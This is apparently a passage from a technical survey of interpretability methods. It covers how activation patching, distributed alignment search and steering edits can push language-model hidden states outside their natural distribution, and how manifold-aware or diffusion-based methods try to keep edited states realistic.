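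The requirements carry over more easily here because the concept layer resembles a loan application. Its coordinates have names, so the number of changes does not depend on an arbitrary rotation, and every value ranges from 0 to 1. One can check whether a combination of concepts is plausible by looking it up in labelled data, and a birdwatcher could often tell without the data. Because the prediction depends only on the concept values, an edit cannot change a copy of a concept that the later layers ignore, which could happen in BERT. However, the model passes on probabilities instead of strict zeros and ones, and Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that one concept's value can carry information about others, as in other concept bottleneck models.

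These advantages require a network designed around labelled concepts, so they do not help explain an existing network. Such a design is also somewhat less accurate. On the birds, its AUROC for species was 91.4 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent for an ordinary classifier.

Training a model to give sparse counterfactuals also changes how it makes decisions. In one test, Dominici and colleagues made the colour of the shapes a misleading clue to the class. Changing the colour had an average effect of 0.17 on the predictions of a standard concept bottleneck model, but only 0.02 on those of their model, which relied more on shape. They attribute the difference to the pressure to change as few concepts as possible.

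## Edits that produce activations the model never produces itself

Researchers who study language models often edit hidden states by activation patching. They run the model on a source input, save some of the activations, and insert them into the hidden state for a target input. If the model then gives the answer that the source's concept value calls for, they conclude that the copied activations encode the concept. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han, Tartaglini and Potts, contains a short proof that a patched state can be implausible even though every number in it comes from an ordinary run. The paper also measures how far real edits move hidden states from those the model produces itself, and discusses when this undermines the conclusion.

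### Swapping activations between natural states

Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. The source state (r, 0) and the target state (0, r) both lie on the edge. Copying the first activation from the source into the target gives

$$\hat{h} = (r, r), \qquad \lVert \hat{h} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

The edited state is about 41 per cent further from the centre than the furthest natural state. The proof relies on a single bad pair, so it does not show how often a swap leaves the disc. If the source and target are drawn independently and uniformly from the disc, the probability is 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5 per cent.

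Someone could create the implausible nineteen-year-old with twenty-five years of employment in the same way, by copying one real applicant's employment record into another's application.

Grant and colleagues also prove a general result. Let M be the region of natural states and Iᵢ the set of values that activation i takes within it. Every possible swap stays inside M exactly when

$$M = I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_d$$

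which means that any combination of individually possible values is itself possible. To see why, pick any such combination and build it up by copying one activation at a time, each from a natural state that has the right value. If no swap ever leaves M, the finished combination must be in M too. A convex region with this property is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. A dependence between activations that rules out even one combination is therefore enough for some swap to produce an unnatural state.

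Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to find better axes before swapping. It learns a rotation Q of the hidden state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

$$\hat{h} = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The matrix D picks out the coordinates to copy. Training adjusts the rotation Q so that the edited model gives the expected answer as often as possible, and the share of edits that produce the expected answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the model's natural activations fill a tilted box, a rotation can align the axes with the box's sides, which keeps swaps inside it. But a disc looks the same from every angle, so some swaps will land outside it whichever axes DAS learns.

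### How far real edits stray

Grant and colleagues measured the effect of three methods on language models. They tried mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average states of two conditions, at every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct. For sparse autoencoders, they replaced 2,000 states from layer 25 of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions. For DAS, they took 1,000 edited states from an existing experiment in which a Llama-based model answers questions about prices.

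They compared the edited states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance. This treats each set of states as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

$$\text{EMD}(H, \hat{H}) = \min_{\gamma} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij} \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_j \rVert_2$$

Here γᵢⱼ is the amount of earth that moves between natural state hᵢ and edited state ĥⱼ. Two samples of natural states also differ a little, so the researchers subtracted that baseline. All three methods produced states that diverged from the natural distribution. The autoencoder's states diverged even though the researchers had only passed them through its dictionary, without changing a concept.

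Such a distance can be called large only relative to some scale. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged language models, compares the size of its edits with the natural spread of states between prompts. The edits were 0.06 to 0.13 times that spread in an early layer and at most 0.60 times in a late one.

Even on a sensible scale, an edit's distance from normal activations may not predict its effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes edits to Gemma 3's hidden states at two neighbouring token positions that moved the states about equally far from normal but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. The paper concludes that general disruption of the model did not cause these effects, but an edit at one position could still trigger an unusual computation that an edit at the other cannot.

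### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the computation that the researcher is studying. The simplest case is a change that the next layer cancels out. If that layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, then any vector v with Wv = 0 can be added freely:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W(h + v) = Wh$$

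Many networks apply a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so an edit that changes a unit's input from −1 to −3 has no effect on its output.

In another harmless case, the edit creates an unnatural combination of activations but crosses no decision boundary. Suppose activation b is about 1 when activation a is low and about 3 when a is high, and the next layer uses only the sign of b. Copying b = 1 into a state where a is high creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the next layer responds exactly as before because b is still positive.

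A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a dormant change. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive for natural states in a given context but becomes active after the edit and influences the output. A dormant change has no visible effect in the contexts the researcher tests but alters the model's behaviour in others.

Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim the edit is meant to support. The talk slides for *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguish finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. An edit that works through a hidden pathway is good evidence that the pathway exists, but not that the model normally uses it. Similarly, a change that cancels out by the end of a block of layers does not undermine a claim about the block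 as a whole, but it may mislead a researcher who wants to know what happens inside the block.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described how copying along a single direction can activate a hidden pathway. They combine two perpendicular directions of length 1:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The source and target differ along the disconnected direction, but later layers ignore it. Later layers would respond to the dormant direction, but the source and target have the same value there. If the two states differ by a along the disconnected direction, copying along v adds

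$$\tfrac{a}{2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

to the target. The disconnected half has no effect, while the dormant half can change the answer. Copying the whole state would have changed nothing, because the dormant value would have stayed the same. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction like this in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. Other researchers have since disputed how common such cases are.

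An edit that copies part of a state can therefore have a larger effect than one that copies all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the example above, copying along the remaining direction would add −a/2 to the dormant value and cancel the effect exactly.

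Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses in many models. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged movie reviews, editing one direction learned by DAS in the final hidden state moved the answer three times as far as editing the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state rather than to maximize the probability of the requested answer. A strong effect may therefore reflect how researchers chose the edit more than how the model represents the concept.

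### A circuit with a silent unit

To show that an ordinary edit can activate a hidden pathway, Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit. A hidden state with four activations, h₁ to h₄, feeds three ReLU units, whose outputs u₁, u₂ and u₃ add up to a score s:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75\,h_1 + 0.25\,h_2 + 0.5\,h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

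A positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states, and the edit turns class B into class A by adding the difference between the class averages:

$$\delta = (0.5,\, 0.5,\, 1,\, 0) - (0,\, 0,\, 1,\, 0.5) = (0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0,\, -0.5)$$

| State | Hidden state | Outputs of the three units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
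| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, since both scores become positive. In case 1, the first unit receives 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and the second receives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so neither activates. The third receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and produces the whole score, although it is inactive in all four natural states. A researcher who looked only at the score would wrongly think that the edit had reproduced the circuit's way of recognising class A.

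In case 2, the edited state is also unnatural, because no natural state has a first activation of 0.5. But the three units output (0.25, 0, 0), the same as for the first natural state of class A. If later layers receive only these outputs, they process the edited state and that natural state identically.

Case 2 is therefore harmless to claims about the later layers, but not to all claims about the edited layer. The edit produces a normal result using the fourth activation, which is zero in both natural states of class A. The first unit receives 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, and it would receive zero without the 0.25 from that activation. The fourth activation is positive in the edited state only because that state began as a class B state.

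An extended version of the circuit illustrates dormant changes. Grant and colleagues add a fourth unit that always outputs zero, then a context value c that goes to a new class C. For unit outputs u₁, u₂ and u₃, the class scores are

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5\,u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1$$

and a tie goes to the earlier letter. After the case 1 edit, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B tie at 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The model predicts A as long as c is below 0.75, then switches to C. For natural states, u₃ is zero and C cannot win until c exceeds 1.25. (The paper mentions only the range up to 1.) A researcher who tested the edit at c = 0 would see nothing wrong, yet at c = 1 the edited model would predict C where no natural state would. The case 2 edit causes no dormant change of this kind, because its unit outputs match those of a natural state and so lead to the same prediction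 for every c.

Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their edits diverge and try them in several contexts.

### Why the convex hull is a poor stand-in

To check the circuit, Grant and colleagues propose moving the edited state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of the class's natural states. The score is then no longer positive, which they take as confirmation that the edit had worked only because it diverged. That conclusion does not follow, although their calculation is correct.

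The hull of class A is a line segment, and the score along it is easy to compute:

$$h(t) = (t,\ 1 - t,\ 1,\ 0), \qquad s(t) = \max(0,\ 0.5t - 0.25) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Both edited states have equal first and second activations, so the projection moves both to the midpoint of the segment, t = 0.5. This point is the class average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). It scores zero and every other point on the segment scores above zero, so it is the only point in the hull that the circuit does not classify as class A.

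This happens because the circuit recognises class A in two ways. The first unit responds when the first activation is high enough, and the second unit responds when the second activation is. In an average of the two natural states, both activations are too low to trigger their units. This average is itself divergent by the paper's definition, since no class A input produces it. A curved activation manifold causes a similar problem, because averages of its points can lie off the manifold.

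The projection also removes the effect of the case 2 edit, even though the units' outputs for that edit are natural. A lost effect therefore doesn't show whether an edit used the silent unit, so one has to look at the units themselves.

A related procedure in the paper's appendix has the same problem. It finds the natural states of the intended class that are nearest to the edited state, fits a flat surface to them, and takes v, the part of the edited state that lies off the surface. It then adds v to other natural states and labels the divergence harmful if any of their outputs change by more than a set tolerance. For the circuit, v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) in case 1 and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) in case 2. Adding either vector to the first class A state raises its score from 0.25 to 0.5, so with a small tolerance the procedure labels both edits harmful. Grant and colleagues say the procedure is only an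 approximation.

In the circuit, the hull is too large, because it contains a point that the network does not treat as class A. In a real network, the hull is usually also too small, because it leaves out hidden states that new images produce. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how often the hidden states of new images fall inside the convex hull of the training images' hidden states. They used about a million training images from ImageNet and ResNet18, an image classifier whose hidden states here have 512 activations. With 10 randomly chosen activations, 90 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull. The share dropped to 26 per cent with 20 activations and 1 per cent with 30.

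They also cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. For large d, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of N earlier ones only if N exceeds roughly

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For d = 100, this is about 11 trillion. The ResNet18 results show the same rapid decline, even though real hidden states are not spread evenly through a ball. Balestriero and colleagues add that the decline depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data, so it also occurs on a low-dimensional manifold that curves through many dimensions. A test that required states to lie inside the hull would reject nearly all new unedited states.

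### Training edits to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues also try to prevent divergence while DAS is learning its rotation. For each edit, they collect natural states with the concept values that the edited state should have, and average them to get a target h_CL, the counterfactual latent vector. The counterfactual latent loss rewards an edited state for being close to this target and pointing in the same direction:

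$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{2} \lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert_2^2 - \frac{1}{2}\, \frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert_2 \, \lVert h_{\text{CL}} \rVert_2}$$

The usual DAS loss depends only on the model's output, so it is the same whichever pathway produced the right answer. The new loss compares the states directly. Grant and colleagues first added it to the usual loss, weighted by ε, in the experiment about prices. Small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing the accuracy of the edits.

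They then changed the loss so that it applies separately to the part of the state that encodes each concept, and used it on its own. They built artificial hidden states for this, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Ten classes formed a two-by-five grid in the meaningful dimensions, and they trained a small network to recognise the classes.

| Loss used to train DAS | Earth mover's distance | Accuracy of the edits |
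|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, based on the output | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The distance fell by more than three quarters, while accuracy stayed almost the same. To test whether this helps in practice, they split eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one, and trained a separate network on each. They learned a rotation for one group and tested it on the other. Rotations trained with the counterfactual latent loss transferred better.

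Across 30 training runs, the distance in training predicted the accuracy after transfer with an R² of 0.73. Accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in distance. But the runs used three different combinations of losses, so some of this relationship may come from other differences between the losses. The residuals are also heavily skewed, and a few runs that transferred badly could account for much of the slope.

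The target is an average of natural states, so it can have the same defect as the convex hull. In the ReLU circuit, the target for an edit to class A would be the class average, which the circuit does not score as A. The grid experiment avoids this problem because each class forms a single cluster, but a concept that a network recognises in several distinct ways might not form one.

Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out. The loss also penalises harmless divergence as much as pernicious divergence.

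### Looking for hidden pathways in later layers

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, tries to sort edits automatically. It flags an edited state if its Mahalanobis distance from the average exceeds 2. It labels the divergence pernicious if the edit also has at least a tenth of the largest expected effect, and harmless otherwise.

Neither threshold fits the definitions well. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural states equals the number of activations, so in a layer with 1,024 activations an ordinary state lies at a distance of about 32. As written, the first threshold would flag almost every unedited state. The second threshold depends on how strong the effect is, not how it came about, so it would flag the case 2 edit but not a dormant change.

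Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such measures on networks where they knew the answer. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway resembles the third unit of the ReLU circuit. Its threshold is slightly above the highest input it receives from any benchmark prompt, so it stays inactive unless an edit activates it. Switching the pathway off shows whether a successful edit depended on it.

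In most versions, the pathway pushes individual neurons outside their normal range. In the harder "in-range" version, every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. The same distinction separates domain-consistency from density-consistency in a loan application.

The table shows how well five tests identify the successful edits that needed a planted pathway, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance). Each range covers four models and two tasks, choosing a pronoun and choosing a verb form.

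| Test | Pathways that push neurons out of range | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' procedure | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Keeping later neurons within their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also moving later states towards nearby natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

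Distance from natural states was often worse than guessing at identifying edits that used a planted pathway, because those edits were closer to natural states than the others. Liu and Chen suggest that such a pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking edit, while the model's own mechanism may need a larger one. A plausibility requirement that only limits distance at the edited layer could therefore accept edits that use a planted pathway and reject edits that use the model's own mechanism.

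The last two tests involve rerunning the model with its later neurons held to values seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappears. This works well when single neurons leave their range. It is much less reliable for unusual combinations of neuron values, although moving the later states towards natural ones helps in some models.

How researchers choose an edit also affects whether it relies on unnatural activity. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted out-of-range pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carried most of the real signal,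 almost all of its remaining successes used the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

These experiments show what can happen when hidden pathways exist but do not measure how common they are, so Liu and Chen applied the range test to unmodified models. For standard edits, at most 0.8 per cent of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 per cent of successes on the verb task depended heavily on such neurons when DAS had to avoid the strongest directions. Liu and Chen cannot confirm that these edits used a mechanism foreign to the model, because the test itself may also affect later layers.

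The low figure for standard edits is reassuring only about pathways that rely on out-of-range neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same test caught 80 to 94 per cent of the successes that relied on such neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that relied on unusual combinations of ordinary values.

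## Moving along the activations a model naturally produces

Liu and Chen found that an edited state's distance from natural states poorly predicts whether the edit relied on a planted pathway. Another approach is to map the region that natural states occupy and design the edit to keep the edited state inside it. Researchers first tried this on inputs, to keep counterfactual explanations realistic.

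### Searching a generative model's latent space

Some of the image methods described earlier search a generative model's latent codes instead of pixels. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* that this does not guarantee a realistic result. A generator learns to produce realistic cases only from codes near those of its training examples, and elsewhere it extrapolates. Ordinary gradient descent treats the latent space as flat, so it can pass through a region with no training examples or stop inside one.

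Their remedy changes how the search measures distance. For each code z, their generator outputs a best guess μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z), which they design to grow as z moves away from the training codes. Distances then depend on a matrix that varies from place to place, called a Riemannian metric:

$$M(z) = J_\mu(z)^\top J_\mu(z) + J_\sigma(z)^\top J_\sigma(z)$$

The matrices J_μ and J_σ record how fast the guess and the uncertainty change as the code changes. A step counts as long if it alters the decoded case a lot or sharply raises the uncertainty. The search then moves in the direction

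$$-M(z)^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

where ℓ is the loss for the wanted class. Multiplying by the inverse of M shrinks the expensive parts of each step, so the search tends to bend around empty regions. It can still enter one, but at a high cost. In a test on a curved surface with a hole in the middle, ordinary search went through the hole and the Riemannian search avoided it.

Pegios and colleagues also tried the method on census records, where a classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After 150 steps, the counterfactuals from ordinary search lay 0.41 from the nearest training record on average, compared with 0.05 for the Riemannian search. Ordinary search succeeded in 99 per cent of cases and the Riemannian search in 97 per cent. The Riemannian search is slower, and after 50 steps it had changed the prediction in only 70 per cent of cases. Adding a penalty for moving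 away from the original record cut ordinary search's average distance to 0.14. On a credit dataset, the distances without this penalty were almost the same, at 0.026 for ordinary search and 0.024 for the Riemannian search, but the Riemannian search succeeded in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for ordinary search.

The method relies on the generator accurately estimating where it is uncertain. Pegios and colleagues say that the available techniques for ensuring accurate estimates work only in low-dimensional latent spaces, and theirs had five dimensions. One of their variants measures the distance between two cases in the classifier's last hidden layer, so it uses the geometry of the activations, but it still searches for a new input.

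### A curve through the days of the week

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, applies the same idea to activations. They asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the hidden state at layer 28, near the end of the network, at the position just before the answer.

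Each state has 4,096 numbers, which are reduced to 64 principal components. The states are averaged across prompts with the same correct answer, giving one average for each answer, and a cubic spline, a smooth curve, is drawn through the averages. For weekdays and months the curve closes into a loop, and for letters and ages it has two ends. Moving along the curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday.

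They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, meaning the probabilities it gives to each day and to all other words combined. The weekday outputs also form a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on its neighbours. To compare two output distributions p and q, they take square roots of the probabilities and measure the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \lVert \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \rVert_2$$

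Distances along the two curves were closely correlated, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months. The gap was largest for ages, at 0.999 for distances along the curves and 0.36 for straight-line distances.

### Straight paths and curved ones

A simplified version of the weekday loop shows why the two kinds of path differ. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, Tuesday and Friday are about 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre. The centre is equally far from every day, so a state there gives little indication of which day it encodes. The path along the circle is more plausible than the straight path because it avoids this region, but it is worse on proximity because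 its length is 2.69 instead of 1.95.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the paths in the real model by inserting the states at 50 points along each one and recording the model's outputs. They repeated this with 16 prompts for each pair of values. Along the curve, probability moved steadily from one day to the next. Along the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single day.

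Their naturalness score, which they call energy, measures how far the outputs stray from the output curve. At each point it takes the Bhattacharyya distance to the nearest distribution q on the curve 𝓜, and then adds up the results:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{50} \; \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}} \left( -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_{k,i} \, q_i} \right)$$

Here p_{k,i} is the probability of answer i at point k. Lower energy means more natural outputs.

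| Concept | Prompts | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved paths have about a third of the energy of the straight ones, but the absolute difference varies widely. Dividing the energy by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap between an output and the curve, where 1 means identical. For weekdays, the overlap is 0.99 along the curved path and 0.98 along the straight one, so most of the straight path is also close to natural behaviour. For ages, the overlaps are 0.90 and 0.76. A path can have a high average overlap and still contain a few very unnatural points near the middle.

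Both paths end at the average state for Friday, so the choice of path makes no difference to someone who only wants to change the answer from Tuesday to Friday. They could insert that state directly. The path matters for partial edits, such as gradually turning up a steering vector, and for a search that may stop before the end. Similarly, a loan applicant sees only the counterfactual at the end of the search, so the path matters only if it changes where the search stops.

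The score also depends on the researchers' choice of a smooth curve as their standard. Between the average outputs for Wednesday and Thursday, the spline contains smooth blends of the two, whether or not any prompt produces them. This is part of why an edit that passes smoothly from one day to its neighbour scores well.

### Surfaces and moving pictures

The method can also handle two concepts at once. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model long lists of nouns generated by random walks on a 5 × 5 grid, from which it learned which words were neighbours. They fitted a surface to the average activations, using the row and column as coordinates. Moving along the row coordinate changed the row and left the column nearly the same. Such an edit is selective, and its sparsity does not depend on how one rotates the activation space. However, the researchers had to supply the coordinates themselves,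 which they could do because they already knew the grid.

A small network that predicts the next frame of a video in which a car drives out of a valley behaved similarly. Moving along a curve in the hidden layer made the car climb the hill smoothly, while moving along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars. These images are better evidence than the accompanying scores, because the "output" distribution is calculated from the distances between a hidden state and the average states for each position, so some agreement between activations and outputs is built in.

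### From outputs back to activations

If the two curves describe the same structure, it should also be possible to recover the activation curve from natural outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 target distributions along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would produce them. The search began from a straight line and could change 32 of the 64 components.

Each resulting path received an R² score, which equals 1 when the path lies exactly on the activation curve. The scores were 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight paths scored between 0.23 and 0.42. Since the search started from a straight path and did not use the activation curve, these scores are fairly good evidence that the outputs constrain the activations.

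This is weaker evidence that natural outputs come only from natural activations, because the comparison uses only the directions in which the activation curve extends and misses any departure in other directions. For months, letters and ages, the researchers also added a small penalty on unusual activation lengths, to keep the search away from what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". This suggests that the same natural outputs can come from unnaturally long activations, as they can from an edit that uses a hidden pathway.

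All four tasks have a known order, and the concept is also the answer, so its effect can be read from the next word. Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work abstract concepts, such as refusal, and intermediate concepts that the model uses to reach a different answer. An example of an intermediate concept is a red shoulder patch that helps a network name a bird. Nobody knows in advance what shape it has in the activations.

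### How much of the original state survives

Most concept edits add something to a particular hidden state. Manifold steering instead replaces the part of the state that lies along the 64 principal components with a point on the curve, and keeps only the rest. How much of the original state this preserves depends on the number of prompts.

The weekday task has 49 prompts, whose activations can differ from their average in at most 48 independent directions, so 64 components capture every difference between them. The part of each activation outside those components is the same for all 49 prompts, so keeping it preserves nothing about the particular question. The same is true of the letters task, which has 48 prompts. For months and ages, the part outside may contain some information specific to the prompt. In every task, the later layers can still use the states at earlier positions in the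 text.

For the straight path, the researchers overwrote the whole state, including the part outside the 64 components, so straight edits might have had worse energy scores because they replaced more. This calculation rules that out for weekdays and letters, where both kinds of edit replace the same information. Replacing more could still explain part of the difference for months and ages.

A single curve of average states leaves out distinctions that the model represents. The average state for Wednesday, for example, combines "two days after Monday" with "three days after Sunday". When Wurgaft and colleagues grouped a larger Llama model's prompts by how many days the question added, each group formed its own ring, and the answers were less certain for larger numbers. Using the single curve is like a counterfactual that replaces a refused applicant's record with the average record of approved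 customers, when it could have changed only the applicant's income.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four tasks on the version of the model trained to follow instructions, with about 1,000 prompts per task. They confined both the straight and the curved paths to 64 components, so that both kept the same amount of the original state. They also tested a method that learns distances from the model's outputs. It trains an encoder φ so that two hidden states have similar codes when they lead to similar output distributions, and then uses the metric

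$$G(h) = J_\varphi(h)^\top J_\varphi(h) + \epsilon I$$

where J_φ records how the code changes with the hidden state h, and ε is a small constant. This method needs a list of the possible answers but no labels for individual prompts. The table compares the three methods (the energies are on a different scale from those above).

| Concept | Energy, straight | Energy, curved | Energy, learned metric | Final probability of target, straight or curved | Final probability of target, learned metric |
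|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The curved paths had almost no advantage over the straight ones here, but neither kind changed the model's output much. On the weekday task, only 29 per cent of the edits made the target the most likely answer, and an edit can have low energy just because it barely changes the output. The near tie therefore does not show that path shape is unimportant when an edit works.

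The learned metric reached its targets more often, but it replaced the entire hidden state, and Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of its strength. Its outputs for letters and ages were also less natural than those of the other methods. In these experiments, stronger edits tended to keep less of the original state.

### A generative model of activations

A curve fitted to labelled averages covers one concept at a time. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead train a diffusion model on hidden states from all kinds of text. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples.

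For training, they ran web documents through a Llama model and collected one billion hidden states from its middle layer. They mixed each state z₀ with random noise ε in a proportion set by t:

$$z_t = (1 - t)\, z_0 + t\, \epsilon$$

A second network takes the mixture and t as input and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the state to the noise. Starting from noise and moving in small steps in the opposite direction produces a plausible hidden state. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this second network has 3.4 billion parameters.

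Luo and colleagues repair an edited state by mixing it half and half with noise and then removing the noise in 20 steps. Because the denoiser was trained only on natural states, it tends to fill in natural details. Adding more noise lets the denoiser correct the edit more freely but preserves less of the edited state.

Repair is needed because stronger steering edits tend to produce worse text. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a language model's leaning towards a concept separately from its ability to give a coherent answer. As they strengthened an edit, the leaning grew and then levelled off, while coherence was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. They attribute the decline to states leaving the activation manifold. Their formula fits the measurements well, but it assumes this cause, so the fit does not establish it.

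Luo and colleagues offer more direct evidence because they change the state after steering and check whether the text improves. They steered with 500 random features from a sparse autoencoder, with vectors for three personality traits, and with vectors for positive or negative sentiment. In each case, projection gave stronger concepts at the same level of fluency. For the trait "evil", they could raise the strength from 2 to 3 without losing fluency. Most of the scores came from a language model judge, but a separate sentiment classifier and a measure of the text's probability gave similar results.

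The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical hidden state, which is when ordinary steering does the most damage. Denoisers trained with more computing power improved steering more. Since the edit stayed the same and only the repair got better, this result supports the view that unnatural states cause part of the damage.

### What projection can undo

Projection also loses some useful information from states that need no repair. When Luo and colleagues replaced a language model's unedited states with their projections, its prediction loss rose by 0.051, less than the 0.198 rise from sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

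A simple case gives an idea of which information is at risk. Suppose natural states follow a normal distribution and have variance λ along some direction, after the rescaling that Luo and colleagues apply. With an exact denoiser and many small steps, the share of a departure from the average that survives projection is, on average,

$$\frac{(1 - t)\sqrt{\lambda}}{\sqrt{(1 - t)^2 \lambda + t^2}}$$

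| Natural variance along the direction | Share kept with a quarter noise (t = 0.25) | Share kept with half noise (t = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 30% |
| 1 | 95% | 71% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% |

Projection removes most of a movement in directions in which natural states vary little, much as a covariance-weighted distance would discourage such movement. This is intended, but a rare fact about the prompt may also lie in such a direction, and the denoiser cannot distinguish it from an artefact of the edit. If the concept itself has little natural variance, projection also weakens the change the researcher wanted.

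At the other extreme, a state 10 standard deviations out along a direction with variance 10 would still be about 9.5 standard deviations out after projection with half noise. Real activations are not normally distributed, and a diffusion model can learn limits that are not included in this calculation. Even so, denoising a state does not guarantee that it ends up in the natural region.

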